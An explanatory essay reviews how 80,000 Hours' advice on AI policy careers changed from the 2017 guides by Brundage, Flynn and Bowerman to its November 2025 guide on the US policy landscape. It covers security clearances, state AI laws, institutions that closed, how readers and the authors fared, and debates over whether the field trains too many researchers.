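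Good relationships help in policy work. 80,000 Hours quoted Ed Feulner, a founder of the conservative Heritage Foundation: "people are policy". Successful people in Washington have a wide range of friends they can call on when an issue comes up. One official thought it essential to at least appear extroverted when first meeting someone. Several people with government experience recommended finding a fast-rising official, winning her trust and becoming indispensable to her. They thought that, with skill and some luck, this could give a person more influence sooner than almost any other method. It is also risky, because a protégé may lose her prospects when her mentor leaves.

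Kalil knew that his colleagues already had too much to do, so he made it as easy as possible for them to help him. If he needed his boss to persuade a member of the cabinet, he drafted the email and asked his boss only to check and send it. To do this for other people, he had to learn which requests were easy for each organisation. Toner similarly said in her interview that anyone who wants several offices to approve a document has to know what each of them cares about. For a member of Congress, that includes being re-elected.

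80,000 Hours warned readers against scheming, which is a little at odds with the advice to attach oneself to a rising star. It wanted people to be honest, and to take particular care if others knew them to be effective altruists, because one member's bad behaviour could make officials distrust the rest. That risk comes with building a close-knit community with its own career network, as Flynn had encouraged readers to do. 80,000 Hours also advised people to practise discretion early by remembering who had told them each piece of confidential information and who was allowed to hear it.

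Many national security posts require a security clearance. According to 80,000 Hours, one may be harder to get for applicants who have used recreational drugs in the past five years, hold a second citizenship or have many close foreign friends, especially from countries hostile to the United States. It advised readers to keep records of their foreign travel and addresses for the past ten years, with someone who could confirm each address. Some fellowships, including the AAAS scheme, also required men to have registered for a possible military draft.

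The clearance rules matter more because Bowerman accepted Clark's criticism that the article had too little about defence. He said that much of American AI policy would be worked out in national security, and that he was excited to see people specialise in it. But 80,000 Hours had also been encouraging people to become China specialists, who tend to make friends in China, and those friendships could complicate getting a clearance. 80,000 Hours listed this conflict among the topics of the interview with Toner, who had spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI. Anyone hoping to combine the two careers had good reason to ask about clearance before moving abroad.

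### Readers outside the United States

Brundage had written for an international readership, but Bowerman focused on the United States and warned foreigners that some of the best jobs there would be closed to them. He was more encouraging about the European Union when a reader asked about it in the comments on 80,000 Hours' forum announcement, but added that British citizens might do better to focus on British policy.

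In the revision, 80,000 Hours suggested that foreigners consider universities, think tanks, the British civil service and work as a China specialist. They could also consider US policy, especially if they had a chance of becoming citizens. Gaining citizenship takes years, and people who keep their first nationality might still have trouble getting a security clearance. The route 80,000 Hours ranked first was more accessible, since companies can employ foreigners who can get a visa, and DeepMind was in London.

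Some of the advice also needed changing for other countries. Bowerman said on the podcast that Britain's Ministry of Defence had less power within government than its American counterpart, so discussions about AI were more likely to happen in the Cabinet Office or the Government Office for Science. A British reader would therefore do better to learn about policy on new technologies in general than to specialise in defence. Clark's suggestion of starting a newsletter applied in other countries too. Charlotte Stix already wrote one on AI in Europe, someone at Harvard had just started one on India, and Bowerman thought there was room for another aimed at officials in London.

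## How the advice was revised, withdrawn and replaced after 2019

The three texts are no longer current advice. 80,000 Hours still hosts Brundage's guide, under a notice that it is over five years old and "likely to be outdated". The notice probably dates from June 2022 or later, since the guide turned five that month. It identifies no particular mistake, and its wording suggests that 80,000 Hours puts the same notice on other old articles. In the notice, 80,000 Hours links to a newer guide to AI policy but advises US citizens to start with Bowerman's article, which now opens by recommending a third guide, from November 2025.

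The summary of Flynn's post now has "(No longer endorsed)" above it, with no date or reason. A reader who asked for an update after three years got no answer in the thread. Luke Muehlhauser's *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* linked to the post in July 2021, and 80,000 Hours' description of the AI policy path linked to it that November. These links don't show when the label was added, because people can cite a post after its author has disowned it. The label also covers the whole post, so readers can't tell whether Flynn changed his mind about the research bottleneck, about holding back from concrete proposals, or about something else. Some of what he recommended, such as building career capital and seeking influential government jobs, is still standard advice.

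Bowerman's article lasted longest, because 80,000 Hours revised it in July 2023. The revision quotes Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, launching a framework for AI legislation that June. 80,000 Hours recommended work on safety standards, tests of AI systems and a possible licensing regime. Its listed aims included slowing down new systems if progress was likely to outpace people's ability to control them. In 2017, Flynn had not known whether governments should pay for more AI research. 80,000 Hours still described the best approach as very uncertain, but it now named policies.

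### The November 2025 guide

80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* starts from the claim that the US government may be the most important single influence on how AI develops. It then discusses where in American policy a person could do the most good, and spends little time on whether to work in government. The online copy mentions a law from January 2026, so 80,000 Hours has edited it since publication.

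The first half gives five heuristics: build career capital, work backwards from the most important issues, find levers of influence, prepare for "policy windows", and consider personal fit. For example, a reader most worried that competition over AI could lead to war might start with one policy the guide suggests, which is to make access to the most advanced chips conditional on strong safety and security practices. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, controls exports of these chips, so it has formal power relevant to this policy. A White House office or a think tank has no such authority but may be able to persuade the people who do, which 80,000 Hours calls informal power. The reader can then compare specific jobs in all three places.

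In 2017, Brundage thought there were few good proposals to promote. Flynn listed strict liability for AI accidents among the questions that nobody could yet answer. By contrast, the 2025 guide gives liability rules as an example of a policy against catastrophic misuse, though 80,000 Hours notes that its examples are not necessarily the best policies.

Policy windows, periods when politicians are suddenly willing to act on an issue, have largely replaced the critical junctures in Bowerman's article. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*. By the guide's count, restricting cigarette advertising took nine years after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. Unlike a critical juncture, a window may produce only a minor law that the next Congress amends. Windows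 are also more common, so an official is more likely to be in office for one.

The second half covers five kinds of institution: the Executive Office of the President, federal departments and agencies, Congress, state governments, and think tanks and advocacy organisations. Much of the older advice remains. 80,000 Hours still values contacts, warns that ties to one party can limit later opportunities, and describes think tanks as a way into political appointments.

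| | Bowerman's article, as revised in 2023 | The November 2025 guide |
|---|---|---|
| **AI companies** | First of seven ways to start a career | Not among the five kinds of institution |
| **Congress** | Fifth of the seven | A strong performer might rise from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years |
| **Degrees** | A top-six law or policy school, or a top-ten computer science department | A short or part-time master's for people who expect the key decisions soon; a PhD is usually not worth the time |
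| **Value of prestige** | "Perceived wisdom in DC" | 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees under Biden, and 21% in Trump's first term |
| **Chance of success** | Estimates of how many people reach senior posts | No comparable estimate |

The Ivy League figures are better evidence than hearsay. They suggest that the value of a prestigious degree depends on who is president, even if the degrees themselves explain only part of the difference between 41% and 21%. That difference is large enough to matter to someone about to borrow money for an elite law degree, because she can't know which party will be hiring when she graduates.

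80,000 Hours no longer tries to cover every way into AI policy work. It refers readers to Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a website with over 100 guides to fellowships, internships, degrees and particular institutions. This is sensible because such details go out of date quickly, and people with experience of each institution can correct them. But the 2025 guide also lacks the long discussion of why most entrants might achieve little. The numbers in that discussion were weak, but it gave readers a reason to ask about their odds. Someone who reads only the newer guide will learn more about where power lies than about their own chance of gaining it.

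State governments have risen the most in the recommendations since 2017. Brundage treated them mainly as places to learn, except for California. 80,000 Hours now recommends California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington as places where people can affect AI policy directly. State jobs are usually less competitive than federal ones, and one capable person can have more influence because staffs are small and have little technical knowledge. Large companies may also follow a big state's rules everywhere. However, Congress can often override state law.

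Two of the heuristics can conflict, because building career capital takes years and 80,000 Hours thought that the most important decisions might come within three to five years of November 2025, or roughly 2028 to 2030. A student who begins a three-year law degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2029, perhaps too late to have much influence. Someone who started as a congressional intern in early 2026 and rose quickly could be in a useful job by 2028. The guide therefore favours jobs in Congress, short degrees and fellowships such as Horizon and TechCongress for people who take the short estimate seriously. It still recommends that everyone build some career capital, except those highly confident that human-level AI will arrive by about 2027.

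### How readers and authors fared

There is little evidence on whether the advice worked. The career changes that 80,000 Hours counted in 2018 were those people attributed to its advice, but someone who had read Brundage's guide, listened to his interview with Wiblin and then spoken to Bowerman would probably struggle to say which had made the difference.

*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, which a pseudonymous writer posted on the EA Forum in early 2019, is the best-known account of a failed job search. The writer had applied for 20 positions in 12 months and received no offers. The jobs were in building the effective altruism movement, in supporting work such as grant-making, and in longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a priority. The writer had repeatedly heard that the movement was short of talent, and took the rejections to mean "we meant capable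 people. Not you." Had the writer known how competitive the jobs were, they would have chosen more carefully and looked for other useful careers sooner.

In a reply on 4 March, one reader linked to the post in which Flynn had warned, 17 months earlier, that even extremely talented people would find it hard to contribute directly. 80,000 Hours had also tried to correct the impression that getting hired was easy, publishing *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* in November 2018, which also links to Flynn's post. So the warnings were available, but many people had already heard a simpler message.

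The applicant's experience is weak evidence about AI policy careers in particular. Few effective altruist organisations were hiring, and each vacancy could attract people from the whole movement. A person who followed Bowerman's advice and applied to congressional offices would have faced different competition. But the post influenced people who were choosing a career. One of them, agent18, wrote in *Is EA bottlenecked* that they had been relying on 80,000 Hours' surveys to decide which skills to learn. Reading about the 20 applications led agent18 to examine the evidence for a talent shortage and completely change their view.

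*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a longer attempt by a software developer, who took a graduate degree in international affairs to work on AI policy. Neither the teachers nor the policymakers on the programme knew what backpropagation, the basic method for training neural networks, was. This fits Brundage's view that technical knowledge is rare in policy. It also shows a difficulty with Dafoe's suggestion that students could study AI in ordinary university departments. The developer's supervisor could not judge a thesis on how states should prepare for an AI crisis, and insisted on finding someone outside the faculty to help.

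The authors' careers diverged. Brundage joined OpenAI and left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted more independence, more freedom to publish and more time for problems that affect the whole industry. Flynn was the founding assistant director of GovAI and then a research fellow at CSET, according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*. In 2022 he lost the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Oregon, although a political committee funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had spent over $10 million to support him. Bowerman runs 80,000 Hours.

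On this record, none of the three took the long federal career that Bowerman's article recommended. Bowerman made his career in Britain, so he could hardly have done so, and Brundage had worked in the US government before he wrote his guide. Their careers show how easily people move between universities, companies, think tanks and nonprofits, as 80,000 Hours had expected. They are weak evidence of how an outsider would have fared, because all three already had good contacts in the field when they gave the advice.

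None of this isolates the effect of the guides. People read them because they were already interested in AI policy, and many would have entered the field anyway. The field also grew for other reasons, including large grants from Open Philanthropy and the public attention that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Even a reader who got a job because of a guide may have taken it from someone almost as good. If there are 20 vacancies and a guide raises the number of applicants from 100 to 200, 20 people still get jobs and 100 more are turned down. Employers benefit only to the extent that the people they hire are better than those they would have hired otherwise. A fair test would compare readers with similar people who never saw the guides, but there is no sign that anyone has run one.

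### Strategic clarity and the first AI laws

Flynn wanted people to prepare while researchers worked out a strategy, but four years later the researchers had made little progress. Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance, had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. He found very little agreement on which goals would do more good than harm. They disagreed, for instance, on whether faster or slower AI progress would reduce the risk of catastrophe. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years before, perhaps partly because the field now had more experienced people, and so more opinions.

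He gave two further reasons why his team struggled to spend money well. The first was that few people shared its concern for the long-term future. He estimated a few thousand worldwide, based on a survey in which 40% of effective altruists named the long-term future as their top cause and a guess that there were 6,500 active members, which gives 2,600. The second was that it was hard to define research projects that would clarify strategy if the researchers did not share that concern. This is a practical version of Flynn's bottleneck, since there was money for research but few questions that an ordinary academic could take away and answer usefully.

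The research that Muehlhauser had found most informative since 2015 largely addressed big but fairly well-defined questions, unlike the work Flynn was looking for. He listed forecasts of when advanced AI might arrive, measurements of how AI systems improve with more computing power, and CSET's studies of the semiconductor supply chain. He also included Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which is more speculative. His choices lend some support to those of Flynn's reviewers who had doubted that disentanglement was the central problem in 2017.

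In another change from the earlier advice, Muehlhauser told most people who wanted to do strategy research to work first in a key government, a top AI laboratory or ideally both. He also advised them to study many subjects and talk to experienced researchers. Flynn had expected officials to take direction from strategists, but Muehlhauser thought strategists needed to know what officials could do. A critic commenting on Flynn's post had made much the same argument, based on experience of the medical establishment.

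His advice on timing was less useful. He expected an "AI crunch time", when people would make the most important decisions, to begin between 2025 and 2060 if it came this century, and to last 2 to 15 years. Someone who was 25 in 2017 would be 33 in 2025 and 68 in 2060. With a range that wide, she could only plan to become useful fairly early and stay useful for a long time.

The field still lacked strategic clarity in 2023, and MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) called this a key bottleneck in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, they had sent questions to 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable, and 107 replied. They asked how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and what overall plan they would propose for managing advanced AI.

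Meanwhile, legislators went ahead with regulation. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. California's SB 53, signed the following month, took effect in January 2026. It protects whistleblowers at the leading AI companies, introduces reporting of safety incidents and requires large developers to publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

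These laws confirm klevanoff's prediction that AI would not stay neglected and that governments would make policy whether or not strategists were ready. They do not prove that waiting was a mistake, because that depends on what earlier proposals would have achieved, which nobody knows. The American laws are also mainly about transparency, and a state can require a company to publish its safety plan without first deciding whether one developer or several should build the most powerful systems. If the plans lack substance, the legislature can require more, and in the meantime researchers can study what has been published. Flynn's exception for robust recommendations could have covered rules like these, but his short list did not include them.

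Flynn had also worried that early laws would be hard to undo. In the United States, however, state AI laws turned out to be vulnerable to federal action. In June 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws. According to 80,000 Hours, an executive order that December sought to weaken state regulation through lawsuits, conditions on federal funding and a national framework to override it. Someone who had spent years helping to pass a state law would now need allies in Washington to keep it in force.

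### Employers and schemes that disappeared

The early guides rightly told people to stay flexible, but they did not foresee which institutions would fail. Flynn had thought FHI's shortage of staff was holding back the whole field. According to FHI's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, stopped the institute from hiring or raising funds from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. GovAI survived because it had already left the university to become a separate nonprofit.

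People who took junior operations jobs at FHI in 2017 did not necessarily lose by it, since the contacts and experience would still have been useful elsewhere. But the case complicates Flynn's account of what the field lacked. FHI had an international reputation and wealthy donors, and could find applicants. After 2020 it lacked permission to employ them, a problem that recruitment advice could not have solved.

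Brundage and Bowerman both listed the Presidential Management Fellowship, which brought people with advanced degrees into the federal government. It had existed since the 1970s and must have looked like one of the safest ways in. In an executive order of 19 February 2025, *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy*, President Trump told officials to end the program. Students who had chosen a master's degree partly to qualify for it then needed another route into government.

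Career civil service jobs may also have become less protected from politics. Bowerman's article presented them as a way to stay in government under either party. The law still requires agencies to hire for these jobs on merit, but 80,000 Hours noted in 2025 that some analysts saw political vetting in the Trump administration's recent hiring policies. If they are right, career jobs are less secure and less distinct from political appointments than readers could have assumed in 2019.

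The 2023 revision of Bowerman's article ranked AI companies first as a place to start, but the 2025 guide does not include them among its institutions. 80,000 Hours gave no reason for the omission. It may not be a judgement against the companies, because the guide is about where people make American public policy. Readers who rely on the 2025 guide will no longer learn of the earlier ranking.

Brundage's departure from OpenAI is one reason for caution about working at an AI company. He did not tell others to avoid OpenAI, and he still called it an exciting place for many kinds of work. But an employee of one company may find it hard to publish freely or to recommend rules for the whole industry. New laws add to the problem. In 2019 a company's policy team could help officials who had few views on AI, but by 2026 it might be negotiating over rules that would cost its employer money. Experience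 on such a team is still valuable, but an official hiring from one has more reason to ask whose interests the candidate was used to defending.

### Whether the field trains too many researchers

By 2025 the field had many programmes for newcomers, which it had lacked in 2017, and people began to argue about their purpose. In an EA Forum post that year, *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, a writer named Clay argued that nearly all of them aimed to produce researchers and that research was not the most neglected kind of work. Clay had been through a selective fellowship for school-age students and then spent six months applying for others without success.

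Longterm Wiki summarises the argument as saying that the problem reinforces itself. Young people who want to help see mostly research programmes and train for research, even if they would be better at running an organisation or persuading politicians. When an organisation later needs a manager or an advocate, former research fellows have an advantage over outsiders with more relevant experience, because they have spent months among people it knows and can more easily show that they share its values. Clay wanted organisations to coordinate their programmes and someone independent to study where talent was going.

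Clay cited a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, who identified leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as more neglected than research talent. Longterm Wiki also reports broad consensus among the leaders of AI safety organisations that research is not the most neglected career, though Clay had described this more cautiously, as an impression from conversations with a small number of people. The survey was also small, and its respondents may know more about the vacancies they cannot fill than about how much good each kind of work would do.

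*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* supports part of the complaint. It reports that the field has strong programmes for young technical researchers but lacks senior ones to supervise them. Training for policy and governance is less robust, and organisations struggle to fill operations jobs, a difficulty Flynn had complained of in 2017. The review adds that information about policy is scarce, although a few sources point to a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy skills.

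Training programmes matter because employers recommend them. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reported on a survey that he and Benjamin Todd had conducted for 80,000 Hours among people running organisations in the field. Asked how applicants could improve their skills, several respondents named the same few programmes. If those programmes select mainly for research ability, a good organiser may fail to get in and then lack the experience that employers look for.

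Some of the advice for people in policy had already moved away from formal training. In 2017 Brundage suggested reading roughly three AI papers a week. In 2024 he stressed clear writing, fluency in the field's jargon and hands-on experiments with AI, and warned against relying on credentials alone. Experimenting had become much easier by then, because anyone with an internet connection could test a powerful chatbot. Doing so gives a policy analyst specific questions to ask AI researchers, though it doesn't replace time spent with them.

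The survey of leaders could also lead readers into the mistake made by the applicant with 20 rejections, who had heard that organisations were short of talent and concluded that they would be easy to join. A student who hears that policy expertise is neglected could make the same mistake, because the shortage may be of people with ten years in Congress rather than of graduates who want to work there. Before giving up research for policy, she should find out which jobs employers cannot fill and how much experience those jobs require.
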